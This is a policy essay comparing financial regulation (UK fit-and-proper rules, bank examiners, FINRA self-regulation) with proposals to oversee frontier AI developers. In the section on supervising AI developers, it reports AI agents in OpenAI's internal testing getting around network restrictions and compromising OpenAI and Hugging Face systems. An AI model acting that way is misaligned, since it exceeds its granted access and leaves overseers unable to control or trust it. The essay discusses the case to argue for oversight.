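The PRA did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly or recklessly, and it acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the migration from November 2017. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

The case suggests that regulators can hold executives responsible for a technology without settled standards. The PRA could ask what a careful executive would have done about a supplier's letter and a series of failed rehearsals, without needing a technical standard for moving a bank's computer systems. A regulator could ask similar questions of an AI company's head of safety who approved a release because a contractor said the tests were going well.

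But the fine came five years after the failure, which is a long time in AI. A competence test probably would not have helped either. Before joining TSB, Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so on paper few people were better qualified to judge its work.

### How well the tests work

Evidence on the British regime is mostly opinion. The law firm DAC Beachcroft wrote that it "has been widely hailed as a success" and that regulators abroad have copied it. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, more than nine in ten of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. A 2019 FCA review of banks found that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for, but many banks could not show how well they assessed their certified staff. Firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that its rules have failed, and neither the evaluation nor the review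 measured whether misconduct fell. The regulators extended the regime to different kinds of firm in different years, so researchers could in principle compare firms covered early with those covered later, as they did for the FCA's sandbox.

Enforcement cases under the senior managers regime are scarce. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and described this as their first case under the regime. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* omits that case and calls Abarca's later fine the first for an individual's conduct under the regime that the law firm was aware of. O'Connor, writing for the legal service i-law, described the Abarca case as relatively rare. The low number could mean that managers now take more care or that regulators find these cases slow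 and difficult to win, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

Better data exist on American financial advisers, who must register and whose disciplinary records are public. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied every registered adviser from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15%. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, which gives a regulator good reason to look at people's histories.

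About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* reports that 44% of those with records found work in the industry again within a year. The article suggests that many ordinary investors don't know the public register exists. British firms must ask a candidate's recent employers for references, partly to stop people from hiding their records when they change jobs.

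On these figures, about 70 of every 1,000 advisers would have a record, and about 23 of those would be repeat offenders. A stricter test that banned advisers for life after a first offence would prevent the later offences of those 23. It would also exclude about 47 people who did not offend again, at least during the study, and it would prevent none of the 70 first offences.

Screening can also fail when the warning signs are visible. In 2010 Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, became chairman of Britain's Co-operative Bank with the regulator's approval. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013. Flowers later told a parliamentary committee that it had about £3 billion of assets, when the true figure was about £47 billion.

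### The current reform

The government and regulators want to halve the cost of the British regime. In the Treasury's consultation, firms complained about having to do thousands of assessments a year, and several said the certificate had become a formality. A minority warned that weaker rules would make standards less consistent or reduce accountability below the top level. Most of the 58 responses came from firms and their trade associations, which would save money if the change went ahead.

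HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* explains that, under changes that took effect in April 2026, a temporary senior manager can stay in the role until the regulator decides whether to approve them, provided that the firm applies within 12 weeks. The regulator has three months to decide, so someone could run a department for nearly six months without approval. This is a modest risk at a bank, where a successor can usually reverse a bad decision, but a temporary manager at an open-weight AI developer could approve publishing a model that nobody can recall.

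The October proposals go further. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of the regime's cost, which implies that firms now spend about £434 million a year on it. The FCA acknowledged that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. In Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, lawyers warned about letting firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027, and removing the certificates requires a change in the law. The UK Parliament's page for the *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) listed it as before the House of Commons in late November.

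The proposals keep senior managers personally responsible and reduce routine checks on everyone below them. An AI regulator with few staff should probably start the same way.

### Naming someone at an AI developer

The fit-and-proper test could be applied to a frontier developer, which is an employer with defined jobs and a board that can remove people. A regulator could require Developer A, which publishes its model's weights in the five-party example, to name one executive responsible for safety testing, another for security and another for the decision to release. Of these, the release decision matters most for an open-weight developer. An executive whose career depends on that decision has good reason to demand better evidence before approving a release. The executive might also block safe models, because they would be personally penalised for a bad release, while most of the benefits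 of a good one would go to other people.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a narrower scheme as part of a plan for an industry regulator under government supervision. Each developer would designate "safety officers", who would form a standing industry-wide committee. They could raise emerging risks directly with the regulator's board. Officers who sign off on required safety evaluations might need a licence from the regulator. Thomas compares this to the professional bodies of actuaries and lawyers, and argues that licensing would make officers personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another company.

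The portable credential could be the most useful part. A safety officer who loses a job for refusing to sign could find another more easily with it, and the company would have to find a replacement willing to risk a licence on the same evaluation. But the chief executive may be the one who decides whether to release, and a safety officer who cannot stop a release is mostly someone to blame afterwards. Abarca, by contrast, had managed the migration he was fined for. The British approach would cover the chief executive too.

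Other rules and proposals assign responsibility within AI companies, but none lets an official reject the person a company chooses. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and have a top executive sign a yearly statement. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to allocating internal responsibility for systemic risks. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy provided for a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to oversee how the company carried it out.

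Fines might also have less effect in AI. Thomas gives about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer's pay. At the TSB case's percentages, a safety officer on that salary would pay $150,000, or $105,000 after settling early. Someone who also owns shares worth tens of millions might hardly notice the fine, especially if the release raised their value. The PRA can increase a fine that seems too small to deter, and an AI regulator would need the same power. A ban is a stronger threat, but a banned researcher could still work abroad or publish models from home.

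Bank D, which drafts replies to borrowers with Firm B's version of A's model, already has senior managers whom the PRA can hold responsible. After the TSB case, they would be unwise to rely on a letter from Host C, which runs the model, saying that it works well. TSB could have demanded better evidence from SABIS under its contract, but D has no contract with A or B, and C may know little more about the model than what is in its public description.

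### Volunteers, anonymous users and foreign publishers

More than a thousand researchers contributed to BLOOM, an open-weight language model released in 2022. Few of them could have stopped the release, so assessing them all would have been pointless. A regulator could have limited its assessment to the main coordinators. But bank managers accept personal liability partly because the job pays well, and a volunteer has much less reason to accept it for a model that strangers can use for anything.

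Firm B, with 20 staff, has people to assess, but one founder might be chief executive, head of research and safety officer. The regulator could still check that founder's honesty, but dividing responsibilities among named people would achieve very little.

Suppose User E, who downloaded B's version, also fine-tunes it and posts the result under a pseudonym. No employer makes the first check or gives a reference, and the regulator has no appointment to refuse. E could earn a reputation under that pseudonym from earlier models, which would provide some record, but anyone with a bad reputation could open a new account.

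Foreign publishers are usually identifiable, but, as with licences, the regulator has little to withhold from them. If a foreign company opened a British office, the regulator could assess its local manager, but that person might have no influence over how the company trains models. Banking groups raise a similar problem. HFW reports that the PRA is extending one senior-manager role to people who control a British firm and strongly influence its daily management, whatever the group's structure. This works because there is a British firm to regulate, which is not the case when a foreign laboratory only puts files on the internet. Checks can be slow even when foreign candidates are willing, and firms told the Treasury about trouble with overseas references and delays to criminal-record checks.

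Thomas would require American companies that deploy such models to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards. This would give officials a company they can punish, though that company may know very little about how the original publisher trained the model.

### Judging competence without a profession

Actuaries pass examinations in a body of knowledge that changes slowly, but AI safety has no such body of knowledge. Researchers disagree about which tests show that a model is safe to release, and an examination written this year could be out of date next year. Requiring experience at a frontier developer would limit the candidates to people from a handful of companies, many of whom would hold shares in the firms they were supposed to restrain. Those shares are probably a bigger worry than the debts financial regulators look for, so an AI regulator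 would have to give conflicts of interest much more weight.

A licensing body could begin by checking only that safety officers understand the law, can explain what a test result does and does not establish, and have not misled a regulator or employer. The harder judgments would be left to a duty to take reasonable steps, which can change as good practice changes. But a safety officer might not know in advance what counts as reasonable, and some good candidates would refuse the job. Several firms told the Treasury that Britain's individual accountability rules already deter international candidates, particularly Americans.

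### Favouring and excluding people

Vague standards also give officials room to reward friends and punish critics. An official who disliked a company could decide that its head of safety lacked experience or had a poor reputation, and the company would struggle to prove another motive. When the US government restricted AI releases in the summer of 2026, it had published no criteria. A character test without published criteria would be even easier to abuse, because a person's reputation is harder to measure than a model's performance.

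Thomas points out that the US president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so placing the test in such an agency would offer little protection. This is a reason to let an industry body issue the licences, but professions have used licensing against competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it. An AI licensing body could similarly exclude competitors by defining competence as experience at its member companies.

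Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court would help prevent both kinds of abuse. The regulator could also refuse candidates only for reasons it can document, such as false statements to officials or an undisclosed financial interest. It would then reject fewer unsuitable people, but rejected candidates could see the evidence and contest it. Appeals would have to be quick, because a company is unlikely to keep a senior job open for a year while a candidate appeals.

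## Continuous examination by public supervisors

British regulators assess most senior managers before they start a job. Supervisors then keep examining what those managers' banks do, and they monitor the largest banks all year round. Several American proposals would put similar examiners inside AI companies.

### How a team supervises a large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout, Hirtle and colleagues, 2015) describes this work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. Some supervisors, such as the OCC, keep staff at the biggest banks' offices, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

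The supervisory team spends most of its time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that a large bank sends it on its business lines and controls. Team members also regularly meet people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Over several years, they learn who makes the decisions at the bank and which reports its managers actually use.

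Every year the team also plans deeper reviews. In one, it might examine how the bank estimates the cash it would need in a run by reading files, interviewing staff and checking calculations. In a horizontal review, examiners ask several banks the same question at once. Supervisors did more of these after 2008 because teams that each studied one bank had missed risks that the banks shared.

If the team finds a problem, it usually tells the bank in a confidential letter. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and an urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank replies with a plan, and examiners later check whether it has fixed the problem. If it hasn't, the supervisor can ask the bank's board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is also normally private, and then issue a public order. The team also gives the bank a confidential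 rating. A poor rating can stop the bank from buying other firms, so managers have a reason to take private criticism seriously.

Even a large team of examiners has to choose what to examine. In May 2012 *The New York Times* reported that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 staff from the OCC worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None worked in the chief investment office, whose London traders lost about $6 billion that year. Examiners at an AI company would also have to choose among hundreds of projects and training runs.

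### Does closer supervision reduce risk?

Supervisors spend extra time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Records of staff hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A medium-sized bank may therefore get more attention in a district of small banks than a similar bank gets in a district of larger ones.

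Hirtle and colleagues compared such banks and found that the closely supervised ones made less risky loans, had less volatile earnings and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is encouraging, because the usual complaint about supervision is that it makes banks lose business. But being the most prominent bank in a region might itself make managers cautious, and the study measures ordinary banking risk rather than rare disasters.

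*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses an office relocation as a natural experiment. In 1983 the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of the office's 48 supervisory staff moved with it. Examinations in the district fell from 261 in the year before the move to 173 in the year after, although the rules had not changed.

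Associations in the affected district responded by taking more risk than those in other districts, growing faster and putting more money into risky property. The district included Texas, where a property boom would have encouraged some of this anyway, so the result depends on how well the researchers allowed for local conditions. The result is still probably the best evidence that examination itself matters. Many of the associations had little capital and all had insured deposits, so their owners could keep the gains from a gamble and leave the government with most of the losses. An AI developer whose mistakes mainly hurt outsiders has a similar incentive to take risks.

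### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also find the right problems but fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

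The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that examiners had identified much of the trouble before the bank failed. In late 2021 they issued six findings on the bank's preparations for large withdrawals. In August 2022 they rated its governance deficient and began work on a memorandum of understanding, and in November they criticised how it modelled interest-rate risk. When the bank failed, the memorandum was still unfinished and 31 findings were open, about three times the average for similar banks.

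The review offers several explanations. The bank moved to a different supervisory team as it grew, which delayed some of the work. Staff felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led the review and blamed looser policies that predated his appointment. His successor, Michelle Bowman, has argued that examiners spend too much time on procedures and too little on serious financial risks. In 2025 she announced that the Federal Reserve Board would cut its supervision staff by about 30%. The 31 findings fit either account, because the examiners may have been too timid or may have buried the two or three urgent problems among many minor ones.

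Credit Suisse, which collapsed in the same month, had a similar history. Between 2018 and 2022 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews there and recorded 382 points that needed action. FINMA has since argued that it needed stronger powers, including the power to fine banks.

Delay would do even more harm at an open-weight developer, because the supervisor loses most of its options once the weights are published. One remedy is to require that if Developer A, which publishes its model's weights in the five-party example, has not fixed a serious problem by the release date, it must postpone the release unless a senior official approves it in writing. American bank law has had a similar rule since 1991, which automatically restricts a bank when its capital falls below set levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital looked adequate almost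 until it failed. AI has no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio, so an unresolved finding would have to trigger the postponement.

### The argument for supervising AI developers

Wills proposes giving supervisors of frontier AI the same combination of private information and discretion that bank supervisors have. A company could not legally carry out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. At first, officials would mostly collect reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more information when something worried them, and pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

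Starting slowly makes sense because, as Wills accepts, many of the worst risks from AI are still speculative. The government could get early warning without first having to write detailed rules about dangers that may never appear. However, companies would not always know what the supervisor wanted.

Supervisors could also see models that a company uses internally and has not released. Fortune (2026) notes that critics have called such use a blind spot. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing that, between May and July 2026, got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside examiner might have missed it too, but one reading the security logs could have asked about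 the traffic in May. A test tied to public release would not have covered it.

Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three tests for when a government should use supervision: no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, the objective matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI passes. The first test seems the hardest to pass, because nobody has tried strict liability or detailed disclosure on frontier developers for long enough to know that they fail. Both have obvious weaknesses, though, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and disclosure does little for bystanders.

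The proposal for "dedicated continuous supervision" goes further and would assign each official one company to follow continuously. In its full form, this is rare outside banking and nuclear power, largely because it is expensive. The expense is supposed to be justified when the stakes are high, the business is complex and changes quickly, and there are few firms.

Economists can estimate what past banking crises cost, but the largest harms from AI are forecasts. The incident at OpenAI makes some of those forecasts more plausible but does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. A government could reasonably decide that a small chance of an enormous loss justifies paying for examiners, though bank supervisors no longer have to make that kind of judgment.

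AI clearly meets the condition on complexity and speed, so an annual inspection would miss a lot. But complexity also makes an examiner's job harder. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital and cash with accepted standards. AI safety has no such standards yet, so an examiner who wanted to delay a release would often be setting one expert opinion against another.

Continuous examination requires that there be few firms to supervise, which is the easiest condition to check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, fewer than the eight banking groups that had dedicated Federal Reserve teams in 2014. Assigning 20 examiners to each laboratory would take 100 people. The condition holds only while frontier models remain expensive to develop. It fails for derivative models, because no government could assign a team to everyone who posts a model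 on Hugging Face.

### Capture, pay, discretion and security

Regulatory capture means that officials serve the firms they oversee at the public's expense. Some hope for a job at the firm (the "revolving door"), while others come to see things its way after years of working beside its staff. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) offers unusually good evidence on leniency. State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so their ratings of the same bank can be compared. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. *Inconsistent Regulators* links the gap to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources, and finds no support for the revolving door explanation.

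That finding matters for AI because a national government may treat its leading AI companies much as a state treats its local banks. Rules about examiners' future jobs would do little to change that. Bank regulators do use such rules, and US law bars some senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they examined. Regulators also move senior examiners to a different bank after about five years, but an AI supervisor with only five companies to oversee would quickly run out of new assignments. Horizontal reviews also help, because they show an examiner who has grown used to one company's habits how the others work.

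The supervisor also has to hire people who understand the technology. At $1 million a year each, which Thomas gives as a benchmark for high-quality AI engineers, 100 examiners would cost:

100 × $1 million = $100 million a year, or $20 million for each of five companies

That is 2% of the $1 billion in annual research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose as a threshold for regulation. The companies could pay it through fees, as national banks do for the OCC. The obstacle is more political than financial, because few legislators want to pay an examiner several times their own salary. Congress freed the bank regulators from the ordinary civil-service pay scale in 1989, but not to nearly this extent. Wills hopes that public service and real authority would attract people for less. Some would surely come, but a supervisor that relied on these motives might lose them after two or three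 years.

Discretion also lets an official treat a company too harshly or punish it for political reasons, which is the opposite danger from capture. Confidentiality makes both capture and unfair treatment harder for outsiders to notice. Since 1994 US bank regulators have had to offer banks an internal appeal against important supervisory decisions, but few banks use it, perhaps because the same examiners will go on supervising them afterwards. An appeal to a court or a separate panel would be safer for an AI company.

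Narrowing the examiners' job would also help. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the most advanced AI companies, with full access to their facilities and models, but limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. Keeping examiners out of business decisions would be hard in practice, because publishing a model's weights is a business decision and, for an open-weight developer, also the main security question.

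Finally, supervisors who hold confidential information are targets for spies. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had read its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. A stolen frontier model could do far more damage than a stolen loan file. Supervisors can reduce the risk by testing a model on the company's premises and never taking a copy away. According to Fortune, the Trump administration's unpublished testing framework would instead keep submitted models in high-security environments that log all access. This protects the models well if officials run the environments competently, but it adds another place to attack. The risk of theft largely disappears once a model's weights are published, because the files are no longer secret.

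### Government examiners or hired auditors

American policymakers disagree about who should examine AI companies. The draft SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors published on 2 December 2026, comes closest to bank supervision. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Bank supervisors can similarly restrict a bank's growth, although they usually do so after finding a problem.

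The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original bill on 23 July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among its first cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties rose with the size of the developer. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organisations", and each very large developer would have to retain one to continually assess its governance, monitoring and safeguards. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents, and penalties under the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It still relies on verifiers,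 as does the MONITOR Act.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the Trump administration has secured voluntary promises from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, though no deadline applies to the audits themselves. Also by 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then.

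| | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examiner | Government evaluators | Private verifiers with a government licence | External auditors |
| Who engages the examiner | The government | The developer | The developer |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | No | No |
| Power to block a release | Commerce Secretary | Government | None given to the auditor |
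| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Bill under revision | Voluntary promises |

Under the accord's timetable, the auditors start work before the companies must have their standards in place. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, but these auditors may have to check a company against rules it wrote for itself a month after hiring them. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find, and it will exist long before any evaluator under the SAFE AI Act could begin, because that bill has an 18-month delay.

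Some companies have promised outsiders better access than the accord requires. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator with that access might learn nearly as much as a bank examiner, but would have no authority to stop anything, and the company could presumably end the arrangement.

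The best evidence on hired auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors instead, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group then cut their emissions.

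The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which one mattered most, and measuring smoke is much simpler than judging an AI model. But Congress could easily copy the design. Developers would pay into a fund, and the Commerce Department would assign the verifiers, repeat some of their tests and decide where each one would work the following year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, would begin with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once there is a market that can resist capture. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly thinks that, with about five laboratories to assess, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. This seems right for now, provided that the government hires enough people. The institute was reviewing a proposal that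 would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If the agency were understaffed, models would be released before it had finished evaluating them. If developers instead had to wait for the evaluation, understaffing would delay safe models, and the companies would have good reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

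### What examiners at A cannot see

For an open-weight developer, examiners would be most useful before publication. At A, they could inspect the training data, read failed test results left out of the public report, and see how A's own staff use the model. They could also insist on a test suited to open weights, in which A would fine-tune a copy of the model to remove its safeguards and make it as dangerous as possible. The examiners would then judge the release by how much that copy helped an attacker. OpenAI ran a similar test before it published gpt-oss-120b.

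This requires the rules to cover open models. In August 2026, Fortune reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models for the administration's testing, or what submission would mean. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

After A publishes its model, the examiners there would see little more than the public does. They could ask A what it had heard about misuse, but A has no record of what people do with their copies. If the model were closed, the examiners could look for patterns in customers' requests and check whether A had acted on them.

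A government could send examiners to Firm B, which fine-tunes A's model and has 20 staff, but a bank-style team would be about as large as the company. Occasional visits would be more sensible, but there might be thousands of firms like B. User E runs B's version on a home computer, keeps no reports and has no managers to interview. If E removes the remaining safeguards, the examiners at A will probably find out only if E posts the altered model or somebody traces an attack back to it.

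## Industry self-regulation under a public agency

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and can overrule it. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). In 2026 Google proposed an SRO for frontier AI, and the US Treasury Secretary helped to develop a similar plan.

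### How FINRA works

A firm that buys and sells securities for American customers must register with the SEC and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. Because almost all brokers must join, FINRA's rules govern at least one side of nearly every securities trade in the country.

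FINRA drafts rules on customer protection, record-keeping, employee supervision and other matters, and files them with the SEC. A minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval. This often takes a few months, which is faster than Congress usually amends a statute.

Suppose a firm's brokers persuade retired customers to buy risky bonds because the brokers earn a high commission on them. FINRA's examiners might notice the pattern in the firm's records, or a customer might complain. If FINRA brings a charge and the firm contests it, a FINRA panel hears the case and can fine the firm, order it to repay the customers, suspend the brokers or bar them for life. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

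Expulsion is the heaviest penalty FINRA can impose on a firm. A brokerage outside FINRA generally cannot trade for the public, so expulsion may shut it out of the securities industry altogether, as a Cato Institute post (2026) points out. Much of FINRA's authority depends on this threat, because firms pay their fines to keep the membership they need to operate.

### How federal control grew

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left most of the regulation to the stock exchanges, which already disciplined their own members. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it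 merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

NASD membership was voluntary at first, but the Maloney Act let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. A firm that stayed out therefore paid the same prices as the public and struggled to make a profit. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983, after the SEC had spent nearly two decades regulating the remaining outsiders itself.

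Self-regulation worked worst where members shared an interest in overcharging their customers. Members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed their commissions for most of its history, and the SEC did not end the practice until May 1975. The next month Congress gave the SEC much more control over self-regulatory organizations. They now needed SEC approval for more of their rules, and the SEC could rewrite their rules, review more of their disciplinary decisions and enforce federal law directly.

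The new powers did not prevent another scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, a market that the NASD ran. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them paid an extra $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its dealers, and required it to give the public more say on its board.

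The Cato post calls this long shift the federalisation of self-regulation. The private body survives, but the government increasingly decides what it does. An AI body would probably undergo the same shift after its first scandal. That is a reason to give its supervisor strong powers from the start, because the first serious AI failure could do far more damage than an overpriced share does.

### From a white paper to a private club

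In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI regulation. Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, notes that Google's white paper adopted the same structure and called the proposed body a "FARO".

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind popularized this idea in an essay published on 14 July, which proposed an industry body overseen by a public agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit frontier models to the body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the body could slow the industry down if necessary.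 Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which republished the report, adds that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan but that President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions in June. It was unclear who would fund the new body or what it would test.

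Officials drafted an executive order to create an SRO, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that work on it had stopped. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the halt to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against an industry standards body.

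On 14 September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted by Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Trump had also dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA.

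On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight with a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. According to Wallstreetcn, Meta and many open-model developers would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

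The planned authority would be self-regulation without the public agency. It most resembles the New York Stock Exchange before 1934, which disciplined its members but answered to no federal regulator. The exchange could threaten to stop a member from trading there, but the authority has no obvious equivalent. Antitrust law may also obstruct it, because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Meta and Nvidia did join the White House accord on hiring auditors, so their leaders may object less to outside checks than to a body that could bind them.

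### Thomas's design

The early proposals gave little detail on who would sit on the new body's board or how it would punish a company. Thomas's July article supplies much of this detail and revises some of the April version.

Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because members would be tempted to set it in their own favor. The agency could also designate a company that had clearly arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Developer A in the five-party example would not be a member, because its open-weight model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

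Thomas would build the agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organization but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

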